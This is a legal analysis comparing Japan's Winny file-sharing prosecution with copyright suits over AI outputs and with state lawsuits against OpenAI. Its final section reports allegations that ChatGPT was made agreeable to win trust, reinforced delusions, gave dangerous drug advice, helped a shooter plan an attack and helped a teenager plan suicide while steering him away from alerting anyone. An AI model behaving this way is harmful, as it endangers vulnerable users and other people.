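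In *Copyright and Innovation*, a reply to his critics, Carrier (2013) describes an interviewee whose company could block nearly all the files the record companies named. The record companies still demanded that none of their music be available through it. Another interviewee was warned that defending a lawsuit would cost $15 million to $20 million. Interviewees also complained about damages of up to $150,000 for each work infringed and about lawsuits against investors personally. A record company official admitted to pressing the most aggressive interpretation wherever the law was unclear.

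Carrier kept the quotations anonymous, but he sent all 31 people the words he planned to use, and 28 confirmed them or suggested small changes. The law review checked the other three against recordings. He is therefore unlikely to have misquoted anyone, but the people he quoted could still be wrong about what caused events ten years earlier. People whose companies failed have an obvious reason to blame the lawsuits. Carrier answers that the record executives he interviewed gave similar accounts, which makes the findings more credible.

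The larger problem is that the Napster litigation coincided with the collapse of internet shares. *Lost in the Clouds* (Lerner and Rafert, 2015) notes that American venture investment fell by almost 90 percent between 2000 and 2002, mainly because of that collapse. Much of the money would have left digital music anyway, and interviews can't separate the effect of the litigation from that of the collapse.

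Marks replied for the record industry in *Debunking the “Stifling Innovation” Myth* that its companies had licensed many new services after Napster and that investment had been strong. Carrier objected that Marks's investment figures covered all media and entertainment, including sports facilities. Both men had ties to interested parties, since Marks worked for the record companies' association and Google had funded Carrier's study, as R&D World reported. Carrier concedes that nobody can say exactly which innovations were lost.

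His interviews are most useful for showing how lawsuits deter people. A company that tries to obey the law may still close if the law is unclear and losing would ruin its owners. That suggests limiting damages and writing clearer rules, which would help developers without exempting them from liability.

### Investors after the Cablevision ruling

Lerner and Rafert studied a ruling that went the other way. Cablevision, an American cable company, planned a video recorder that kept customers' recordings on the company's servers. In August 2008 a federal appeals court held that the system did not directly infringe copyright in the ways the television companies alleged. Businesses that stored customers' files remotely took this as good news, and shares in 25 listed companies with cloud services rose by slightly more than 1 percent relative to the market over two days.

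The economists then compared venture investment in American and European cloud companies from 2006 to 2010. Investment in the United States rose 41 percent, from an average of $131.0 million a quarter before the ruling to $184.7 million afterwards, while investment in the European Union rose 27 percent, from $7.0 million to $8.9 million. They used Europe to estimate what would have happened in America without the ruling, and allowed for changes in information technology investment generally. They estimated that the ruling, together with less favourable ones in France and Germany, brought American cloud companies an extra $728 million to $1.3 billion over two and a half years.

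Those estimates are larger than the actual increase of $53.7 million a quarter, or $537 million over the ten quarters. They imply that without the ruling, American cloud investment would have fallen, to about $112 million a quarter on the lowest estimate and $55 million on the highest. A fall was plausible during the financial crisis, but the result depends heavily on how well a very small European market can stand in for the American one.

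Other checks support the study's finding. Lerner and Rafert found an effect for companies that stored customers' files. They found no clear effect for companies that supplied ready-made software, which had less to fear from copyright suits, and no increase for internet companies in general. The effect was also stronger in the three states where the ruling was binding.

Their evidence from Europe is much weaker. They report that court decisions against online video recorders reduced cloud investment in France and Germany relative to the rest of the EU. But neither country had any such investment in the comparison periods before the decisions, so it could not have fallen. In France it rose to $0.45 million a quarter, though by less than the economists would have expected based on investment in the rest of the EU.

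The study, which a technology industry association helped to fund, is still the best evidence here that copyright rulings affect investment. It doesn't show that the additional investment produced useful software, and the economists say they cannot judge whether society gained overall. Cablevision was accused of infringing copyright itself, not of being responsible for its customers' infringement. Investors choose between companies partly by legal risk, but Kaneko had no investors and wasn't trying to make money, so his decisions may have depended on different things.

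### Arrests and the downloading law

Arresting users did little to reduce Winny's popularity at first. Surveys suggest that the number of users rose by about 70 percent between January 2003 and April 2004, even though police made the first two arrests during that time. More than two years after Kaneko's own arrest, the security specialist Sugiura (2006), in *Winny the pooh*, put the number at 400,000 to 450,000 a day. *新しい技術を用いた倫理的責任のガイドライン設定の課題*, an article on engineers' ethical responsibilities, cites a 2007 estimate of 580,000 current users and 2.22 million former ones.

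Later counts by RIAJ, ACCS and the security company Netagent show a large decline in the number of computers connected to the network. The three organizations used different methods, so only large changes mean much.

| Year | Winny | Share | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 400,000 to 450,000 | not given | Sugiura |
| 2007 | 264,000 | 201,000 | RIAJ |
| 2008 | 181,000 | 209,000 | RIAJ |
| 2014 | 12,000 | 44,000 | ACCS |
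| 2014 | 51,000 | 39,000 | Netagent |
| 2018 | 45,000 | 10,000 | Netagent |

Police first arrested Share users in May 2008, when they detained three people in Kyoto. Monitoring soon afterwards found no great change in the number of computers on the network. Police arrested 11 more people in November 2009, 18 in January 2011 and 27 users of various services in early 2013. The two 2014 counts found between 80,000 and 139,000 computers on Winny, Share and Perfect Dark combined. If the networks were about that size a year earlier, the 2013 operation caught roughly one user in 3,000 to 5,000, so most users could reasonably expect to escape arrest.

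Parliament also made it unlawful, from 2010, to knowingly download illegally uploaded music or video, even for private use. Doing so became a crime in 2012, with a maximum penalty of two years in prison and a fine of two million yen. From 2021 the ban also covered manga, magazines and academic texts.

These changes may have contributed to the decline, but Winny was already losing users before 2010. Some had moved to Share, and others could watch videos on YouTube or its Japanese competitor Niconico. People also kept infringing copyright after they left file-sharing programs. Piracy sites such as the two in the Cloudflare case drew huge audiences, who did not need to share anything.

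A Swedish law provides a clearer test. From April 2009, it allowed copyright owners to ask a court for the names of people behind internet addresses used for infringement. The economists Adrian Adermon and Che-Yuan Liang estimated that internet traffic fell by 16 percent and music sales rose by 36 percent over the next six months. The effects then almost disappeared, probably, they thought, because enforcement was weak. Users evidently respond to such a law, but only while they think they may be caught.

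The claim that pursuing users is enough therefore has little support, but this doesn't show that prosecuting the author works better. Tens of thousands of computers were still running Winny in 2018, fourteen years after Kaneko's arrest and five years after his death.

### Malware on a program without an author

Stopping Kaneko also left Winny's users without anyone to repair the program. Researchers first reported Antinny, a malicious program, in August 2003. People installed it by mistake, and it used Winny to publish private files from their computers.

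Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (2006) warned in *Winnyなんて使った覚えがないのに？！* that people who did not remember using Winny might still be at risk. If a relative had installed it on a shared computer, Antinny could expose work documents that someone else had opened there. Antinny could also leak files that were no longer on the machine. Once a file had leaked, nobody could remove every copy from the internet.

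The leaks continued for years, exposing personal information held by companies and the police. JNSA's *2008年上半期の個人情報漏えい* provisionally counted slightly more than 40 leaks through file-sharing programs in the first half of 2008, about 6 percent of all the personal data leaks it recorded. Only five involved Share or LimeWire. The count does not show how many people each leak affected.

Kidokoro says that Kaneko could not improve Winny while he was on trial, but does not identify any order that prevented him. Kaneko had, however, promised the police that he would stop developing it, and he had good reason to fear another charge if he released anything more. Even fixing a security flaw would have meant releasing a new version to everyone, including infringers.

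The Supreme Court's later test would not have removed this risk. By the end of the Kyoto trial, Kaneko had heard the evidence about how common infringement was, so he could no longer have claimed not to know. He could have argued that a security fix did not make infringement easier, but only as a defendant.

It is uncertain how much a fix would have helped. Antinny was already circulating when Kaneko released the September 2003 versions, so his departure did not create the problem. Many users might have kept their old copies, and malware writers could have adapted their code. Still, he knew the program better than anyone, and the authorities could have let him try by promising not to prosecute him for a release that only repaired the flaw.

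## Copyright claims over what AI models produce

Winny moved files that its users already had, whereas an AI image generator makes the image itself. If a user types only "Ultraman", the name of a Japanese superhero, the model draws him. If the drawing infringes copyright, the company whose computers made it may be the direct infringer. In American civil law, a direct infringer is liable even for infringing unknowingly, so the company's liability would not depend on what it knew about its users or whether it encouraged them.

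Copyright owners also sue AI companies for copying existing works to train their models. Users take no part in that copying, so these suits raise a different question from the Winny case. According to Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025), most earlier suits against AI developers focused on training. In 2025, the film studios put more emphasis on outputs, the pictures and videos that users generate.

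### Who makes the picture?

American courts usually look for the person whose deliberate act produced the copy. In the 2008 Cablevision case, the appeals court held that this person was the customer who pressed the record button, even though the company's servers made and stored the recording. The court distinguished a machine that responds automatically to a command from an employee who carries out a request. An AI developer can argue that a user's prompt to a model is also a command to a machine.

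But Cablevision's customer chose a particular programme and received it. A user who asks for a silver and red giant from Japanese television and gets Ultraman may not have meant to copy anything. Even when a user types the name, the model still determines the costume, pose and background. The developer's argument is strongest when the user uploads a picture of Ultraman and asks for a cleaner version, because that user already has the work, as Winny's users did.

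Decisions about authorship give the copyright owners some support. *生成AIをめぐる著作権法の課題*, by the law professor Tamura (田村, 2025), reports that the US Copyright Office refused to register pictures made with the image generator Midjourney for a comic book. The applicant's lawyer said the pictures had taken hundreds of attempts. The Office replied that Midjourney's users cannot predict what they will get and so do not control the image as a photographer does. Tamura agrees, and compares such a user to someone who picks up stones on a beach until one looks like Cleopatra.

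If the user doesn't determine what the picture looks like, the developer's system presumably does. That doesn't establish who infringes, because a person can copy a work without being the author of anything, for example by photocopying it.

Liability may also depend on where the model runs. A hosted model, which users reach over the internet, generates its outputs on the developer's servers. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the user's computer generates the output and the developer takes no part. A copyright owner with a claim against the developer over that output would mainly have to rely on secondary liability, as prosecutors did with Kaneko.

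### The newspapers' claims against OpenAI and Microsoft

In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, of the federal court in New York, allowed The New York Times and other news organisations to pursue claims that OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had contributed to copyright infringement by users. The users had allegedly obtained long passages of the newspapers' articles from ChatGPT and similar products. *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp*, a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, says the judge found it plausible that the companies knew of this. The newspapers had submitted more than 100 pages of examples, and the Times had warned the companies before it sued.

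OpenAI and Microsoft replied that their products had substantial non-infringing uses. The judge did not think this defeated the claims at that early stage. He also pointed out that, unlike the makers of some earlier products, the companies had a continuing relationship with their users and had allegedly built their models from the works at issue.

Less than a year later, in *Cox*, the Supreme Court limited contributory liability to companies that induce infringement or offer a service tailored to it. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) concluded that an AI developer should not be liable merely because it knows that some users generate infringing material. Copyright owners would have to look for evidence in the developer's marketing, internal messages and product design.

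The continuing relationship that Stein relied on could hardly make the difference after *Cox*, since Cox also had one with its subscribers. The newspapers' claim that OpenAI built its models from their work has no parallel in *Cox*, but it bears more on OpenAI's own copying than on whether OpenAI wanted its users to infringe.

OpenAI asked for judgment on the pleadings, a ruling on the written claims and defences without a trial. The Times responded in June 2026 by dropping its contributory claim against OpenAI, according to *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI*, a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright suits. The Times also asked to bring a different claim against Microsoft, alleging that it had built a computing platform specifically to train OpenAI's models and had given OpenAI access to copyrighted articles. The alleged direct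 infringer in that claim was OpenAI, and the alleged infringement was the training of its models.

In August Stein refused to allow the new claim because the Times and the Daily News had not shown good cause for amending their complaints. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* quotes his orders. Stein also dismissed the newspapers' material-contribution claims based on infringement by users "with prejudice", so they can't bring them again. He dismissed the technology publisher Ziff Davis's active claim with prejudice too, but dismissed its suspended claims about newer models, including o3 and GPT-5, without prejudice, so it can bring those again.

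The newspapers withdrew the claims, so Stein never had to decide whether a user who obtains an article from ChatGPT infringes copyright. The newspapers kept their claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had themselves infringed.

### The music publishers' claims against Anthropic

Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic in 2023, alleging that its chatbot, Claude, reproduced their lyrics. In October 2025 Judge Eumi Lee let them pursue claims of contributory and vicarious infringement. Law360's *Music Publishers Can Pursue Copyright Suit Against Anthropic* (2025) reports that she found it plausible that Anthropic knew people were using Claude to produce lyrics.

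The publishers gave up both claims on April 20, 2026, less than four weeks after *Cox*. Their filing, Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III with Prejudice* (2026), gives no reason. In a footnote, they said that Anthropic had so far declined to agree to the dismissal, and that if it continued to refuse, they would ask the judge for permission to remove the claims from their complaint. Anthropic may have preferred to win a ruling, because its motion for summary judgment was due that day.

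*Cox* explains the contributory claim better than the vicarious one, because the Supreme Court did not change the law on vicarious liability. A vicarious claim against a company that hosts a chatbot isn't obviously hopeless, since the company can exercise control by closing accounts and filtering outputs. Direct profit would have been harder to show. Cox's flat fee had not counted as direct profit, and presumably few people subscribe to a chatbot for song lyrics, which are easy to find elsewhere.

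In January 2026 the same publishers brought a second suit, covering more than 20,000 songs. Wieduwilt reports in *Music publishers drop vicarious claim against Anthropic after Cox ruling* that they later dropped the vicarious claim in that suit too, but without prejudice. They kept a contributory claim about the downloading of pirated material, which concerns what Anthropic's founders allegedly told employees to do, not what Claude's users did.

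The second suit also includes a direct claim over outputs. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked Lee to dismiss that claim in August 2026, arguing that the publishers had not given "even a single example" of an infringing output. In the first suit, Anthropic had agreed to maintain filters against reproducing lyrics, and Lee approved the agreement in January 2025. Effective filters would make examples harder to find. They also do more to prevent harm than the warnings Kaneko put on his website, because they act on each request whether or not the user wants to obey the law.

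### The film studios and the evidence of inducement

After *Cox*, the studios have had more success against MiniMax, a Chinese company that marketed its video generator, Hailuo AI, as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". Disney (2025) and the other studios alleged in their complaint that MiniMax had ignored requests to adopt safeguards that several other AI services already used.

On May 22, 2026, Judge Stanley Blumenfeld refused to dismiss the case. He thought sample pictures generated by the studios' lawyers made it plausible that the service readily produced infringing images. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney, Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), the studios alleged that the outputs often contained costumes, accessories and backgrounds that the prompt had not mentioned. This helps their direct infringement claim, because those details can't have come from the user.

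The contributory claim survived because MiniMax had allegedly advertised Hailuo with the studios' own characters on WeChat, TikTok and Instagram, and had allegedly paid Instagram users to do the same. The law firm Offit Kurman adds that MiniMax sponsored tutorials, one of which explained how to produce "Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in the park". These allegations closely resemble the evidence in *Grokster*. If the studios prove them, they would probably satisfy even the Osaka High Court's rule, because such a tutorial recommends a particular unlawful use to the public.

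Midjourney is a harder case. Disney and Universal sued the company in June 2025. One of their examples, cited in Radel-Cormann's *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney* (2025), is the prompt "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie". The studios mainly argue that Midjourney itself makes the infringing pictures, but they also allege secondary infringement. According to Sterne Kessler's *AI IP Year in Review*, they allege that Midjourney ignored their letters and publicly uses many such pictures to attract customers.

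In July 2026 Midjourney followed OpenAI's example and asked for judgment on the contributory claim. It argued that it had neither displayed copyrighted material nor encouraged users to produce it, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026). The studios answered in August that their complaints contained many allegations of intent and that Midjourney had overlooked their vicarious claim in its motion, as MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026) reports.

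Judge John Kronstadt had not decided the motion by mid-October. The most recent order at that point came on September 29, when a magistrate judge approved arrangements for Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers a complete copy of the images and videos it had used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026).

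The contributory claim may depend on what counts as display. If Midjourney chose pictures of Disney characters to promote its service, it did much the same as MiniMax. A gallery that automatically displays users' recent images is weaker evidence, because it may show only that many users like Disney characters. On the vicarious claim, Midjourney controls its servers, and its subscription fees could count as direct profit if the characters attract users, as the music on Napster did.

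### Chinese and German rulings on the infringer

In 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court decided a case about a website, which it called Tab, that let users generate pictures of Ultraman. Wu (呉, 2025), in *生成AIによる著作権侵害の一考察*, calls it the world's first judgment on infringement by AI outputs. Tab's paying members could generate unlimited pictures. When the Chinese licensee of the Ultraman series asked for "Ultraman", the site produced a close likeness. When the licensee asked for Ultraman with long hair, the site combined his features with those of another cartoon character.

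Tab argued that another company had built the model and that Tab had only connected to it. The court rejected this, because China's interim rules on generative AI count a company that offers someone else's model through a programming interface as a service provider. It held that Tab had infringed the rights to copy and adapt Ultraman, and ordered it to prevent similar pictures from being generated. But it would not order Tab to remove Ultraman from the training data, because Tab had not trained the model.

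The court considered Tab's carelessness when it set damages. Tab had no system for complaints, had done nothing to prevent foreseeable risks and had not clearly labelled its pictures as AI-generated. The licensee asked for 300,000 yuan and received 10,000, partly because Tab had started filtering keywords after the suit began.

Some of these duties have little to do with copyright. A label, for example, shows where a picture came from but doesn't stop it from infringing. The filter was much more useful, and Tab could add it without access to the model's parameters. The judgment therefore gives companies that build services on other people's models a good reason to check the output.

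Wu broadly supports holding the provider responsible. Nobody can tell from a picture alone how much of the likeness came from the user's prompt and how much from the model. But the prompts here gave only Ultraman's name and a general instruction. They didn't describe the stripes on his chest or the shape of his eyes, so the model must have supplied them. Wu also points out that the court inferred copying partly because Ultraman was famous and widely available on Chinese video sites, but didn't explain whether Tab or the company that trained the model had to have had access to him.

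Courts in Hangzhou reached a different result the same year in a second Ultraman case. Users had uploaded pictures of Ultraman to a platform, used its tools to train small add-ons that could draw him, and shared these with other users. The courts treated the platform as having aided its users' infringement. They found that it should have noticed such a famous character and taken reasonable precautions, and awarded 30,000 yuan. The two results are compatible because Tab's users had typed a name, while the Hangzhou platform's users had supplied the pictures and chosen to train an add-on with them.

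In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court went further than the Guangzhou court. GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters and composers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple requests. The court held that OpenAI, not the user, was responsible for these outputs. OpenAI had chosen the training data, designed the model and operated it, so its model largely determined the wording that users received. The judgment was open to appeal.

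The court also held that the model itself contained copies of the lyrics, because it had memorised them during training and could reproduce them. If memorised lyrics count as a copy, a developer who publishes an open-weight model's parameters is distributing the lyrics, and the copyright owner can bring a claim without waiting for a user to request them. Kaneko's program contained nobody else's work, so an open-weight developer whose model has memorised songs would be in a worse position than he was, despite having equally little control over users.

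The Munich reasoning is persuasive when a user asks only for the words to a named song. It would be less persuasive if the user had pasted in half the lyrics and spent an hour getting past a filter, because the user would have done much more to bring about the copy and OpenAI would have tried to prevent it.

### The Japanese guidance of 2024

In March 2024 a committee advising Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs published guidance on AI and copyright, *AIと著作権に関する考え方について*, which does not bind the courts. As Wu explains, the guidance recognises that the infringer may be the user, the developer or the company providing the service. The infringer is usually whoever physically carries out the infringing act, and the committee considers that this is normally the user. But a court may sometimes treat someone else as having carried out the act, as it does under the karaoke doctrine.

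Under the guidance, a provider is more likely to count as the infringer if its model frequently produces infringing material, or if the provider knows that the model will probably produce close likenesses of existing works and does nothing to prevent it. Preventive measures make this less likely. If the model does not often produce infringing material, the provider will probably not count as the infringer, even when a user deliberately asks for a copy.

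This approach gives developers a reason to install filters, but "frequently" is as vague as the Supreme Court's test of whether misuse is more than exceptional. Suppose a service makes 10 million pictures a day and 20,000 of them, or 0.2 percent, infringe. If users asked for protected characters 25,000 times that day, then 80 percent of those requests produced infringing pictures. The second percentage is the better measure for deciding who is responsible, because it shows how well the developer's precautions work, while the first depends mostly on what users want.

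Existing Japanese case law might support a stricter view of hosted models. In the Cloudflare case, the court treated whoever fed a work into the automatic system as its sender. A person who types "Ultraman" feeds in only a name, whereas the developer put the character's appearance into the system through training. No Japanese court had ruled on infringement by AI outputs when Wu was writing in early 2025, so it is unclear whether judges will accept this comparison.

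If a developer counts as the infringer, a court can order it to stop infringing without proof of fault, but criminal punishment for copyright infringement requires intent. A developer has no such intent if its model unexpectedly reproduces an obscure drawing.

### An image generator under the Winny test

If the user is the principal infringer, a Japanese prosecutor would have to treat the developer as an accessory. Under the Supreme Court's Winny ruling, the prosecutor would then have to prove that the developer either knew of a specific planned infringement or was aware that infringing users were too numerous to be exceptions.

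It is easier to imagine the provider of a hosted model knowing about a user's specific plan to infringe copyright than it was with Winny's developer. A prompt might ask for an Ultraman design for the user's online T-shirt shop. But the company's computers usually answer within seconds, without any employee reading the request. A server record doesn't show that anyone knew of the plan, so the prosecution would have to find somebody who did and still helped. That could be an employee who reviewed the account, saw what the user was selling and left it open.

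Liability based on widespread misuse depends on how many users infringe. Generating a picture only to enjoy at home normally falls within Japan's exception for private copying, so the user commits no offence and there is none for the developer to have assisted. Posting the picture without permission can be an offence. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 50,000 ask for protected characters and 10,000 post the results unlawfully. Only 1 percent of users infringe, which is presumably few enough to count as exceptional, but a developer who looked only at prompts might estimate 5 percent.

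At that rate the developer would be safe. That would change if, say, 40 percent of users were posting infringing pictures. Unlike Kaneko, who had no central server, the operator of a hosted model can count the prompts that name protected characters and compare the results with what people are posting online. Managers who had read such a study and left the service unchanged could not easily deny knowing how common infringement was. Because they would be supplying the service every day, knowledge they gained after launch would count from then on.

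A serious attempt at filtering would help the managers because it should reduce the share of users who infringe. It is also better evidence than a warning would be that the managers did not accept the infringement. The developer of an open-weight model is in a position closer to Kaneko's on both points, because it neither sees the prompts nor controls whether users keep the filter.

### An add-on that draws one character

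People often adapt open-weight image models with small add-ons called LoRAs, short for low-rank adaptation. The person making the add-on leaves a large table of the model's numbers, *W*, unchanged and trains two much smaller tables, *B* and *A*. The adapted model then uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers, while a 1,000 by 8 *B* and an 8 by 1,000 *A* contain only 16,000 in total. A hobbyist can train a LoRA on a few dozen pictures of a character and post the file for others to use.

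If someone trains an add-on to draw Ultraman and puts it on a public website, they have no more control over the people who download it than Kaneko had over Winny's users, who also ran the software on their own computers. But the argument that each user decides whether to use the tool lawfully is much weaker here, because the add-on has only one purpose. It is closer to the special burglar's screwdriver in Jakobs's example than to the ordinary one.

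Not everyone who downloads the file is necessarily infringing. Some people will keep their pictures at home, and owners of popular characters sometimes allow fan art. But if 200 people download the add-on and 120 post pictures without permission, 60 percent are infringing, more than the 40 percent that satisfied the court in Kaneko's case. The author would also find it harder than Kaneko did to deny knowing about the infringement, because the author chose the character, collected the pictures and probably named the file after the character. If the website shows what users have made with the add-on, the author can see how they are using it.

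The prosecution would still have to prove that the author perceived and accepted infringement on that scale before a particular user infringed. The author might therefore face less legal risk for the first release than for the tenth, made after users had filled the page with unlicensed pictures. The result would be different for an add-on that worked the same way but was based on a character whose copyright had expired.

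American law might hold the author liable more directly, because an add-on for one protected character could count as a product tailored to infringement. The author would answer that some private or satirical pictures are lawful, and a court would have to decide whether those uses were substantial. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* describes a ruling that suggests how a court might distinguish the add-on from the underlying model. The chipmaker NVIDIA's AI software toolkit allegedly included scripts that downloaded a dataset containing copyrighted books and prepared it for training. NVIDIA compared the toolkit to Cox's general internet service, but the judge looked at the scripts and allowed the contributory infringement claim to continue.

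Under the same approach, a court could hold the add-on's author liable but not the developer of the base model, which people can use to draw almost anything. The developer would be at greater risk if it promoted or trained the Ultraman add-on itself.

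## Crimes and injuries involving AI models

Families and state governments now accuse OpenAI of contributing to much graver harm than copyright infringement. They say its chatbot, ChatGPT, helped users plan shootings and encouraged others to take their own lives.

Some of the four views of the Winny case suit these harms better than others. Copyright infringement was common among Winny's users and did little damage each time, but very few chatbot users commit serious violence, and a single attack can kill many people. A test of whether misusers are more than an exceptional minority will almost never make the maker of a general-purpose chatbot liable, however severe the misuse. The promotion view seldom will either, because established companies don't advertise to murderers or fraudsters. The knowledge view would cover too many companies, since any company with enough users can be certain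 that some of them are criminals.

Liability therefore depends more on whether the developer knew of a specific plan, the other way to meet the Japanese test, and on whether it could have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost. Kaneko never saw what his users were sharing, but someone planning a crime may describe it in detail to a hosted chatbot, and the company can keep a record of the conversation on its servers.

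Suicide is not a crime in Japan, so a person who helps with one cannot be an accessory to it. The Penal Code instead makes such help a separate offence. That offence also requires intent, which would be hard to prove against a developer whose software gave the help.

### American law on aiding

In January 2017 a gunman acting for Islamic State killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul. One victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that lets victims of terrorism claim damages from anyone who knowingly gave substantial assistance. The family said the companies had known for years that Islamic State was recruiting and raising money on their platforms but had done too little to remove it.

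The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). The Court required conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, so that the law would not reach bystanders or mail carriers whose deliveries happen to help a criminal. Courts weigh knowledge and assistance together, and a plaintiff with weak evidence of one needs stronger evidence of the other. The companies offered the group the same service as everyone else, and their recommendation software handled its videos like any others.

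A chatbot gives more direct help than a video platform, because it composes an answer to each question. That strengthens the evidence of assistance, but it doesn't show that the company had the required knowledge if nobody there read the exchange. *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains that the Court resolved a companion case against Google on the same ground and so avoided ruling on Section 230, the statute that protects websites from liability for what other people post. It is doubtful whether Section 230 protects a company whose own model wrote the words.

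Two years later the Court applied the same principles to guns. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* reports that Mexico had sued seven American gun makers and a distributor for aiding dealers whose unlawful sales armed drug cartels. A federal statute shields gun makers from most suits over criminal misuse, but not if they knowingly took part in unlawful sales.

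In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a unanimous Court that aiding usually means helping with particular offences. To be liable for aiding a whole category of crime, a defendant must have been much more deeply involved. A failure to act is rarely enough unless the law separately imposes a duty to act. An ordinary merchant is not liable for every misuse of his goods, even if he knows that some buyers will misuse them. Mexico had not identified any unlawful sale that the gun manufacturers assisted, and much of its case was that they should have supervised dealers more strictly.

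Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson added that Mexico was really complaining about lawful practices that "legislatures and voters have declined to prohibit" (Howe 2025, *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers*). Her point also applies to AI companies if no statute requires the safeguards a plaintiff says they should have had.

Both decisions interpreted federal statutes, so state courts can define aiding more broadly under their own law. But the Court took its principles from the common law that state courts also use. Under those principles, running a chatbot doesn't count as aiding, even if the operator knows that some users are criminals and that stricter filters would stop more of them.

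### What the states say about OpenAI

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Kentucky had already sued Character Technologies, whose service lets people talk to invented characters. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes Kentucky's suit as the first state action against an AI chatbot.

Part of Florida's case concerns Phoenix Ikner, a student accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint* (2026) that Ikner asked ChatGPT how many deaths would bring national attention and when the student union was busiest, and that ChatGPT answered both questions. Ikner has pleaded not guilty, according to PBS.

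Florida says in its complaint that ChatGPT "aided and abetted" killings, but none of the ten counts is for aiding and abetting. Four are for alleged breaches of the state's consumer protection law through unfair practices, unconscionable practices, deceptive claims about safety and reliability, and the collection of children's data. The others are for negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida also sued Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally on every count except misrepresentation.

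With these claims, Florida avoids the hardest parts of proving that OpenAI aided a crime. To prove deception, it must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead reasonable consumers, whether or not any user committed a crime. It can prove a design defect without showing what anyone at OpenAI intended. Even the penalty of up to $10,000 for each "willful" violation requires only that OpenAI should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

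The claims also cover harm that no criminal caused. Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager, died in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly told him he could safely take Xanax, an anti-anxiety drug, with the herbal supplement kratom. Adam Raine, 16, killed himself that year after long conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly helped him plan it and talked him out of a step that might have alerted someone. Nelson committed no offence, so an aiding claim would make little sense in his case. A design claim fits better, because an ordinary user would not expect the product to give such advice.

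Florida argues that ChatGPT is defective for three reasons: it is less safe than consumers expect, its dangers outweigh its benefits, and OpenAI could have built a chatbot without the features that cause harm. The third argument is the most promising, because a court can compare two versions of the same chatbot much more easily than it can weigh several deaths against everything people lawfully do with ChatGPT.

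On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their allegations that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan attacks. These too are mainly consumer protection cases, an approach that had already won $942 million from Meta. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to go well beyond fixing ChatGPT, by limiting the development of self-improving models unless developers can show that the models are aligned with human values.

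### OpenAI's answers

OpenAI told the states that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would add more, but acknowledged that no system is perfect. This is a stronger defense against the charge of neglecting children's safety than against the charge of deception, which depends on what OpenAI told parents and whether it was true.

OpenAI has responded differently to the shooting cases. FOX 35 Orlando's *ChatGPT lawsuit* quotes a spokesman as saying that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available from public sources and did not encourage anything illegal. In court, OpenAI argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company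 also said it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

The point about public sources resembles the argument that Winny's users could have switched to WinMX, which did not persuade Otani. It works better as an argument about damages, since a court should ask whether the attack would have happened anyway. But it doesn't fully answer the families' case. A search engine can also find a building's opening hours, but a chatbot may be asked for them just after several questions about mass shootings, and the sequence can reveal a plan that no single question does.

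If a court agrees that ChatGPT isn't a product, Florida's two product claims will fail, but its claims for negligence and deception can continue. The EU's new directive, by contrast, names software and AI systems as products. According to slides from George Mason University (2026), Character Technologies also argued that its app wasn't a product when the mother of a boy who killed himself sued the company. It argued too that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, bars claims over harmful words. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of that suit continue. She treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and was not yet prepared to call its output speech. The widow of one of the men killed at Florida State University says the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI either, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

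Families have made a direct claim of aiding against OpenAI over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in February 2026. They also allege negligence, in part because OpenAI did not alert the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the suits on December 7. It argued that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person.

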